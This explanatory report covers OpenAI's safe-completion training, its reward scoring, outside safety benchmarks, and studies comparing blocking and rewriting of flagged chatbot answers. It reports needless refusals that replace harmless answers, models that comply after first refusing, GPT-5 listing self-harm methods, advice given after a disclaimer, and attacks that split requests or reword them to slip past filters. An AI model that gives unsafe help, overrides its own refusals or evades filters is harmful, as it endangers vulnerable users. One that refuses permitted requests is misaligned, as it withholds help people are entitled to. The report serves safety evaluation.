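OpenAI trained its earlier models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. That is why o3 answered one wording of the request about igniting a firework and refused the other.

Yuan and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the prompt that o3 had answered. GPT-5 withheld the electrical values and explained why. It pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed pyrotechnicians, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. This response helps someone organize a legal display without giving much help to someone building a bomb.

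The training starts with a supervised stage. The developers attach OpenAI's written policy on the relevant kind of harm to a sample request. A reasoning model consults the policy and answers, and another model discards any answers that break it. The developers then remove the policy from the request and train the new model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The examples teach three kinds of response:

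- *Direct answer*: the model answers in full because the request is harmless.
- *Safe-completion*: the model gives general guidance without operational detail, because policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright.
- *Refusal with redirection*: the model declines, gives a short reason and suggests alternatives, because even a partial answer would be unsafe.

In one training example, a user asks whether he can pay for some gum and walk out with earbuds in his bag. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

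OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. The old version told the model to refuse requests that sought or closely resembled instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new version, the model considers whether its answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so it may give a broad overview of car thieves' methods. Intent still matters. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it could give to someone else.

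The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Two scoring models rate each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. The helpfulness score, *h*, is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. The reward is h × s. (This h is unrelated to H, the cost of harm in the cost rule.)

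### What the reward favours

The table gives invented scores for five possible answers to a request that the policy restricts.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safe overview | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full answer, mild violation | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full answer, severe violation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the best safe answer the model can write is a refusal with alternatives, training pushes it towards the mild violation, because the violation's 0.6 is more than the refusal's 0.5. If the safety scorer gave the same violation 0.4, training would favour the refusal. The result depends on how steeply s falls as violations become more serious. Yuan and colleagues describe the two ends of the scale and place borderline, minor violations between them, but they don't publish the values.

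The result also depends on how good the safe answer is. Once the model can write the overview, which scores 0.7, it no longer gains from the mild violation. Teaching a model to write better partial answers can therefore make it safer as well as more useful.

In this example, a bare refusal and a severe violation both score 0, so the reward doesn't favor a bare refusal over helping with a weapon. A refusal that gives a reason and offers an alternative scores higher, and OpenAI presumably wants the model to learn to refuse this way.

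Multiplying the scores also limits the penalty for a severe violation. Suppose a full answer could be scored as either harmless (s = 1) or a severe violation (s = 0), and a refusal with alternatives scores 0.5. The full answer has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a severe violation is below 50%. Under the cost rule, with H at 1,000 times B, that chance would have to be below about 0.1%. This kind of reward is better suited to everyday harms than to catastrophic ones, for which a developer also needs filters outside the model.

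### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. The prompts covered wrongdoing, sexual content, hate and sensitive information. The researchers compared two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well, so GPT-5 Thinking's better results can't be attributed to safety training alone.

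In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests (those with both honest and harmful uses) safer. Safety on benign and malicious requests stayed about the same overall, but it fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures there were probably less severe. The reward could have caused them, since it can score a mild violation above a safe refusal, but the experiment didn't test this.

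The researchers rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. Training raised the ratings slightly for benign and dual-use requests and by more than a point for malicious ones. Part of that rise comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3. A model that adds advice to its refusals scores higher whether or not the user wanted the advice.

GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. The researchers also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless. On these, the two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, but the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so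 they don't show how often a user would get dangerous help with biology.

Reviewers also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers rated each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and they relied on their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy.

| Models compared | Safe answers, refusal training | Safe answers, safe-completion training | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion training |
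|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved much more than safety, and reviewers still judged about one in ten of the safe-completion models' answers unsafe. OpenAI ran all of these experiments on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the controlled comparison because it used two internal models.

### Later system cards and outside tests

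OpenAI publishes a system card, or safety report, with each major model. The card for GPT-5.6 called the main safety measure "not_unsafe", and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it the "safe completion rate". Despite the new name, a bare refusal still counts as a success, because the rate measures how often the model's responses and actions stay within policy.

OpenAI tests separately for needless refusals, and reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while refusing fewer harmless ones. It runs the tests without ChatGPT's filters, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour. The results also depend on how answers are graded. OpenAI traced a drop in GPT-5.5's score on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

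Outside tests are less encouraging. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks, with each dual-use version reworded four times. GPT-5.4 scored highest for helpfulness within safe limits, but its score was only 0.56 out of 1, and the average was 0.42. GPT-5.4 was about as safe on average as Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, but was more often safe on all three versions of a task.

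The researchers then asked each model how to handle the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely. GPT-5.4 often replied that the request called for a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given unsafe detail when answering the request itself. This failure is a good reason to check the finished answer with a filter, even if the model has learned the policy.

Small changes in wording also affected whether answers were safe. Averaged over the models, all five wordings of a dual-use request got safe answers on 53% of tasks, all five got unsafe answers on 21%, and the results were mixed on 25%. Someone who tried every wording would therefore get at least one unsafe answer on about 47% of tasks.

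These figures are uncertain because a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its scores for dual-use answers differed from people's by 0.78 on average, while individual people differed from the rest of the group by 0.56. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two other model graders. Their counts of needless refusals had a correlation of 0.990, but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.356. They disagreed most about answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or an opening safety message. Many safe-completions have these features, so an operator should have people check a sample of the grades.

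*DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read images as well as text, found that the GPT-5 family safe-completed more often than the other models, but only 7.9% of the time on average. The small GPT-5-Nano had the highest rate, 12.9%, but was also the least consistent when the researchers altered the inputs slightly. Newer models may do better.

### General information can still help an attacker

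OpenAI's method assumes that a high-level answer is safer than a detailed one. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to dual-use requests by type and found that 58.1% of the high-level answers were unsafe, compared with 52.1% of the direct ones. High-level answers often left out the steps but still revealed a useful mechanism or weak point. Of the answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it, only 18.7% were unsafe.

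Suppose someone asks how burglars get past home alarms. A high-level answer might list the common weaknesses of alarms, which is what a burglar wants to know. A reframed answer would explain how to check that your own alarm works and when to call an installer. It would contain more practical detail than the high-level answer but be less useful to a burglar.

The comparison doesn't prove that vague answers are worse than direct ones, because the models chose how to answer and may have given vague answers to the riskier requests. A yes-or-no safety grade also doesn't show how severe each failure was, and a vague unsafe answer probably does less damage than a detailed one. Even so, a filter shouldn't pass an answer just because it contains no instructions.

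OpenAI can reply that its policy already prohibits general answers that materially help a criminal. GPT-5's answer about fireworks left out numbers, but it also shifted the task from designing a firing circuit to choosing certified equipment. Designers who want partial answers should aim for this kind of reframing, which also gives the honest user something to do next.

### Safe answers can add up

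A user can also collect harmless-looking parts over several turns. Suppose each of six safe-completions gives an attacker a different 10% of what he needs and destroys half the value for an honest user. For a single answer, r + u is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the partial answer looks worthwhile. After six answers, the attacker has 60% of what he needs, and r + u for the whole conversation is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Passing everything or refusing everything, or both, would have done less damage on average.

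The usual way of grading answers can miss this. Yuan and colleagues' severity grader receives the whole conversation but is instructed to score only the final response, and an answer that supplies the last missing piece may look trivial by itself.

Refusal training doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can split a task into questions too innocent for any model to refuse. Models can also comply under pressure after first refusing. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often AI agents that first refused a dangerous request carried it out later in the same interaction. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. An operator who sends flagged requests to a smaller model should therefore test that model over long conversations too.

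OpenAI tests Astra against attackers that adapt their questions to its answers. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models. Each answer is therefore safer, but someone still has to check whether the answers provide unsafe help when combined.

An operator can stop users from piecing together a harmful answer from several safe ones by having the filter judge each new answer along with everything the user has already received in the conversation. Attackers can get around that by starting a new conversation, so for serious harms the operator may also need to compare conversations from the same account. This means keeping more of people's private messages, which is hard to justify for minor faults.

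### A warning followed by unsafe advice

A model can sound careful and still give harmful advice. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, found this when they tested three small open models on questions about food. They wrote 11,712 prompts that combined a statement about the user with a request. Some users disclosed an eating disorder or made a misleading claim, such as being a doctor. Some requests were risky in themselves, such as one for a day's meals under a very low calorie limit.

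A co-author, a clinician who specializes in eating disorders, reviewed 268 of the answers. The table shows how many she judged unsafe.

| Statement and request | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither risky | 1 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 7 of 23 |
| Only the request risky | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Only the statement risky | 21 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| Both risky | 15 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 9 of 23 |

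All 60 full refusals were safe, but only 93 of the 208 answers that gave advice (44.7%) were safe. The paper reports 44.7% as the safe share of all reviewed answers, but by its own counts the share is 153 of 268, or 57%.

Pucci and colleagues use the term "disclaimer-compliance" for answers that recommend seeing a specialist and then provide the diet anyway. Only 10 of the 268 answers began to refuse and then gave advice. Warnings followed by advice may have been more common, because the researchers did not count a simple recommendation to see a professional as a refusal.

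The three models didn't have OpenAI's safe-completion training, so the study doesn't show how often GPT-5 or its successors fail in this way. A proper safe-completion would have left out the diet, and a filter has to distinguish it from an answer that gives the diet with a warning. The filter may let the advice through if it treats cautious language as a sign of safety, or if it checks a streamed answer in small chunks and the first ones contain only the warning.

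The study also presents a harder problem for any method that focuses on the answer, because whether an answer is safe can depend on who is asking. "Can I eat butter?" is usually an ordinary question, but for someone with an eating disorder, asking permission to eat can be part of the illness, and even a balanced reply about fat and portion sizes may reinforce it. OpenAI's scoring models see the prompt, so they can take a disclosed illness into account, but many people with eating disorders hide their symptoms.

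### Self-harm

Refusing can harm a person in crisis, which the term C in the cost rule allows for. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that he wants to die and asks about a method. A safe-completion leaves out the method but can acknowledge what he said, ask whether he is in immediate danger, give him the number of a crisis line and encourage him to contact someone he trusts. If a filter blocks the draft, the replacement message should offer the same kind of help instead of a general apology. The operator has to write that message in advance, preferably with clinicians, and make sure the crisis line serves the user's country.

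eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, talked to it about suicide each week. If 1% of them got a bad answer, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI said it had consulted more than 170 mental health professionals, and that it sends especially high-risk conversations to safer versions of its models, which encourage people to seek real-world help.

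Safe-completion training didn't make the first version of GPT-5 reliable in these conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52. With so few prompts, chance could explain some of the difference, but both models gave harmful answers more than 40% of the time.

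The examples suggest how a model can misapply the idea of a safe part. Futurism reported that when asked for common methods of self-harm, GPT-5 listed six, while GPT-4o told the user to get help. GPT-5 also agreed to write a fictional suicide note for the user's parents, offering to do it "in a safe and creative way". A novelist might have a good reason to ask for such a note, but if the user is planning suicide, no wording makes it safe, and the model should refuse and direct the person to help.

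OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 and published scores for both versions on difficult conversations, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The biggest gains are on mental health and emotional reliance, two areas where OpenAI had no such tests when it launched GPT-5. Developers can't expect general training in partial answers to cover a problem they haven't measured.

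In the Astra system card, OpenAI describes more recent self-harm tests in which the user's intent is clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI also tests Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports large improvements over earlier models. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI sets stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and trains the model to encourage them to talk to parents, teachers or other trusted people.

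The clinicians Pucci and colleagues consulted warned that just directing people to official resources may not work, especially for isolated people who want someone to agree with them. They suggested that a model could also slow the conversation down with a reflective question, such as asking whether the person is sure they want to know. This is harder to get right than a preset message because the model has to distinguish ordinary sadness from danger.

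Some American state laws require a referral. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, forbids companies to run a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York has had a similar rule for AI companions since November 2025. California's law exempts bots used only for customer service, so a shop's chatbot may have no such duty there. Customers can still tell it that they want to die, so its operator should decide beforehand how it will respond.

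## Rewriting a flagged answer instead of blocking it

A system can have a model rewrite a flagged answer and then send the new version through the filter. Safe-completion training instead teaches a model to leave harmful detail out of its first answer. Rewriting can give users answers that a block would withhold, but it also creates another chance for a harmful answer to get past the filter.

### Retrying an answer in the wrong format

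Format errors suit rewriting because a program can report exactly what is wrong. Instructor is a library for getting structured records out of language models. Its guide *Retry Mechanisms* describes the usual loop, in which the program adds the error to the prompt and calls the model again.

The loop needs a limit, or a model that can't produce a valid record will keep trying. Nakrani would hand the case on after three failed tries. Pydantic's toolkit for building agents allows one retry by default and then raises an error, according to the company's *Retries*. It counts failed tool calls separately for each tool name and resets the count after a success. A model that invents a different tool name each time never reaches the limit, so an operator also needs a cap on the whole task.

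In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) measured how well retries work with nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each run had three steps, and each step had to produce a valid record within four attempts. Only 75.7% of first attempts were valid, but 948 of 973 runs finished.

Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 unfinished runs. It wrapped all of its first attempts in a code fence, the backticks that chat programs use to display code, and the checker couldn't read them. In the 24 failed runs, a field inside the fence was also too long, but the checker couldn't get far enough to detect this, so the error message covered only the unreadable JSON. By the time the model had dropped the fence and received the error about length, it usually had one attempt left. Verma proposes stripping the fence and checking the contents before writing the feedback, but hasn't tested whether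 this would help.

A useful error message can help more than extra attempts. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested two small models on planning moves in 50 text-adventure games, with up to four attempts at each. With feedback that only identified a command as not allowed, one model won 14 games and the other 8. Adding the failed command and its position raised these totals to 18 and 9. Also listing the allowed commands raised them to 36 and 29. On a subset of 15 games, increasing the limit from four attempts to eight didn't help when the models got only the bare error message.

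The retry also has to reach the model instead of replaying a stored answer. Netresearch's developers noted this as a side benefit of moving their filter inside the storage layers. Their system allows one retry and screens the new answer too.

### Retrying a harmful answer

A format check rarely makes mistakes, but a filter for harmful content misses some of it, and each retry is another chance for a miss. Suppose every draft a model writes for a certain request is harmful, and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. A system that blocks after the first flag delivers a harmful answer 5% of the time. A system that allows three tries delivers one about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), and a system that allows ten tries does so about 40% of the time.

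Retrying looks better if only some drafts are harmful. Suppose half are harmless, and the filter wrongly flags 2% of those. Going from one try to three raises the user's chance of getting a harmless answer from 49% to 84%, and the chance of getting a harmful one from 2.5% to 4.3%. For a mild fault, that is probably worth it. The system can't determine in advance which kind of request it has, but each flag makes it more likely that the request always produces harmful drafts, which is a good reason to stop after one or two retries.

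Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in programming. They had models write programs until one passed a set of tests, then used stricter tests to find wrong programs that had passed. Problems that took many attempts tended to be harder, so a program that finally passed was more likely to be wrong. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even without counting the computing used. For some weak models it was zero. Operators often rewrite with a small model to save time, so this result is a warning to them, although it comes from older models and a different task.

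The 14% figure assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent. A filter that recognizes a dangerous topic may flag every draft about it, in which case retries add little risk. Feedback can increase the risk by steering the model towards what the filter misses. For example, when a toxicity check fails, Guardrails AI can prompt the model again with a list of the forbidden words it found. The model could then remove the swear word but keep the insult.

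### The Microsoft and Goodfire study

In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting flagged answers with blocking them. The researchers work at Microsoft and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They used the 1,250 conversations from Hu's earlier study of prompts and answers, but counted a text as harmful only if people had graded its harm medium or high. Of the unfiltered answers, 46 met that standard.

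They judged each system by what the user finally saw:

- *Usefulness* is the share of all conversations in which the user gets a harmless, relevant answer. A refusal can count as relevant if it addresses the request, but a stock apology doesn't.
- *Harmful Exposure* is the share of all conversations in which the user gets a harmful answer.

The researchers compared four configurations, all with Azure's filter set to flag medium severity and above. Three block flagged text, with one checking the user's input, one the model's answer, and one both. The fourth checks only the answer and rewrites it if the filter flags it. The same filter then checks the rewrite, and the system blocks it if it is flagged again.

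| Configuration | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Block on inputs | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% |
| Block on answers | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% |
| Block on both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% |
| Rewrite flagged answers | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% |

Blocking prompts does badly on Usefulness because 581 of the 618 harmful prompts got a harmless answer. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) make the same objection to input filters for models that read images. Their alternative uses the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be harmful.

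Users got 16 harmful answers when the system blocked on inputs and 30 when it blocked on answers, but mainly because blocking on inputs left them with far fewer answers of any kind. The share of those answers that were harmful was nearly the same, at 2.55% when blocking on inputs and 2.65% when blocking on answers.

### Why the same 30 harmful answers got through

Users saw the same 30 harmful answers whether the filter rewrote or blocked the answers it flagged. The filter never flagged those 30, so no way of handling flagged answers could have affected them.

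The filter therefore caught only 16 of the 46 harmful answers. It flagged 120 answers in total, so only 13% of its flags were right and the other 104 were on harmless answers. This matches the figures in the appendix, where 1,175 conversations ended usefully without a filter and 1,071 did when flagged answers were blocked, a loss of 104.

Most of the gain from rewriting came from undoing the filter's mistakes. Of the 120 rewritten answers, 117 passed the second check, and human reviewers judged all of them safe and relevant. Usefulness was slightly higher than with no filter because the system also replaced the harmful answers the filter had caught.

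The study has much less evidence about rewriting answers that really are harmful, because there were only 16. Even if 17% of such rewrites stayed harmful and got through, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 16. Hu and colleagues say the equal counts don't prove that rewriting is as safe as blocking.

### What the rewrites leave out

For each flagged answer, the system first decides whether to attempt a safe answer or write a refusal that addresses the request. It chose a refusal for 83 of the 120 flagged answers and attempted a safe answer for the other 37. Only 16 of the originals were harmful, so the system replaced at least 67 harmless answers with refusals.

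One user wrote that Hindus are less successful because they are less intelligent. The model's original answer explained why this is false and what accounts for differences between groups. The filter flagged that answer, so the user instead got a short message saying that the request violated a policy against stereotypes and suggesting a discussion of education outcomes. Both versions count as useful, although the original did far more to correct the user.

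The real rewrites could also be vague. The original answer to a request about dating apps for people with particular sexual interests gave a list of apps. The rewrite recommended "safe and inclusive platforms" for people with alternative lifestyles but named none. Reviewers counted it as relevant because it kept some good advice about privacy and meeting in public.

In a closer review of 109 examples, the rewrites averaged 248 words, down from 382, and the refusals averaged 61, down from 326. Some answers about self-harm lost the crisis-line details from the original. The researchers couldn't estimate how often this happened. Neither of their measures would detect the omission, because an answer without a phone number can still be harmless and relevant. An operator could have the application add a prepared crisis message to every rewrite on this subject, so that users get the information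 even if the rewriting model leaves it out.

Part of the vagueness probably comes from how the researchers tuned the rewriter. They used an automated search for prompts that scored well. In the public version of the system, passing the filter counted for 60% of the score, relevance for 30% and a separate harm check for 10%, with extra penalties for clearly harmful answers. A rewriter tuned this way learns to avoid wording that triggers the filter, so when its answer passes the second check, that is weaker evidence of safety than when an ordinary answer passes. A different filter for the second check would be less likely to miss the same harmful content as the first.

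### Choosing a configuration with a harm ceiling

Hu and colleagues recommend setting a limit on Harmful Exposure and choosing the most useful configuration that stays under it. The table applies this method to the three blocking configurations.

| Ceiling on Harmful Exposure | Most useful blocking configuration |
|---|---|
| 2.40% or higher | Block on answers |
| 1.28% to just under 2.40% | Block on inputs |
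| 0.96% to just under 1.28% | Block on both |
| Below 0.96% | None qualifies |

Rewriting is the best choice for the top row if the operator allows it, because it is more useful at the same exposure. But if the ceiling is 2%, rewriting doesn't qualify, and the operator has to block based on inputs, which cuts usefulness by almost half.

Compared with rewriting, blocking on inputs avoids 14 harmful answers and loses 590 useful ones, or about 42 for each harmful answer avoided. Adding a block on answers avoids 4 more harmful answers and loses only 25 more useful ones, or about 6 each. On these figures, blocking on inputs alone is never the best choice, because whenever the first block is worthwhile, the second is too. Under the cost rule, blocking on both is better than rewriting once H is above about 34 times B.

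These counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2.40% figure runs from 1.69% to 3.41%. A system that just meets a ceiling in testing may exceed it in use, so an operator shouldn't rely on a narrow margin. None of the configurations combined an input filter with rewriting, a combination that might have suited a ceiling between the two.

### Results on other conversations

The researchers repeated the comparison with 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot requests. GPT-5 wrote the answers, a different filter checked them, and models graded the results.

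| Configuration | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Block on inputs | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Block on answers | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Block on both | 83.20% | 0.19% |
| Rewrite flagged answers | 95.99% | 0.62% |

The configurations ranked in the same order, but the differences between them were smaller because fewer of the prompts were harmful. Rewriting cut blocks from 4.07% to 0.50% and again left the number of harmful answers unchanged, at 35. About half of the prompts came from data used to train the filter, but the order was the same on the rest.

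Refusals were common here too. Of the 230 flagged answers, the system sent 84 to be refused and 146 to be rewritten. A model grader judged that 31 of the rewrites were mostly refusals, so at most half of the flagged answers became real rewrites. The researchers had validated their harm grader only on prompts, so its verdicts on answers are less certain.

Where to filter matters much less on ordinary traffic. The researchers replayed 150,454 inputs from a live product. Blocking only on answers, instead of on both inputs and answers, would have avoided about 52 blocks and let through about two more harmful answers. Privacy rules prevented people from reading these conversations, so an automatic grader assigned the labels and nobody could check its work. The replay also didn't measure Usefulness or test rewriting.

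All of these tests used single exchanges, and the main one used only English prompts that people had written to include a lot of harmful content. Results might differ when a user argues with a refusal over several turns. Blocking based only on the answer is a poor choice for agents, which may act before they write one.

### How long a rewrite takes

The researchers tested eleven versions of the rewriting system on the main set of conversations. Usefulness ranged only from 94.1% to 95.0% by automatic grading, but speed varied widely. Routing and rewriting took 13.8 seconds on average when a language model decided whether to refuse and what the subject was, and those two decisions took up about 13 seconds of that. Replacing that model with probes on a small model cut the total to 0.47 seconds. Versions that used GPT-5 to write the new answer took more than 17 seconds even with probes.

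The 0.47 seconds don't include generating the original answer or running the two filter checks. Azure's filter took between one and just over two seconds per call on average in the researchers' set-up, so the user would wait several seconds longer. The public version of the system averaged 1.6 seconds for the same stage, and the slowest tenth took nearly four seconds or more. The system also can't stream the answer.

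The average delay is low because only flagged answers need a rewrite. The faster version added an average of 0.045 seconds per conversation across all 1,250 conversations. A more accurate filter would trigger fewer rewrites, so users would see more of the original answers.

### Other ways to repair an answer

Other researchers give the rewriting model more information about the fault. *RAIL Guard* (2026) describes a system that scores each answer on eight dimensions. If the score is too low, the system passes the results to a safety-tuned model, which uses them to rewrite the answer. Ray and Goyal's games suggest that specific feedback should help. But the most helpful part of the feedback in those games was a list of acceptable alternatives, which a harm score doesn't provide.

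The system can correct an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a guardrail reviews the tool call an agent proposes and can tell the agent to revise the step or refuse the task. If the whole task is harmful, the agent must stop calling tools and explain why in plain text.

A model can also repair its answer as it writes. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) describes a monitor for preventing privacy leaks. It interrupts the model, has it correct the text so far and then lets it continue. The user notices only a brief pause. This protects a phone number only if the monitor interrupts before the number appears on the screen.

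Replacing only the harmful words keeps more of the original text but can change its meaning. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests a guard model on prompts rather than answers. The model finds the words most responsible for an unsafe score, masks them and fills the gaps with safe ones. In the paper's example, a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world becomes a harmless one for the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe". Someone writing a disaster novel would get an answer to a question they never asked. An application that makes such a change should tell the user, who can then reword the request.
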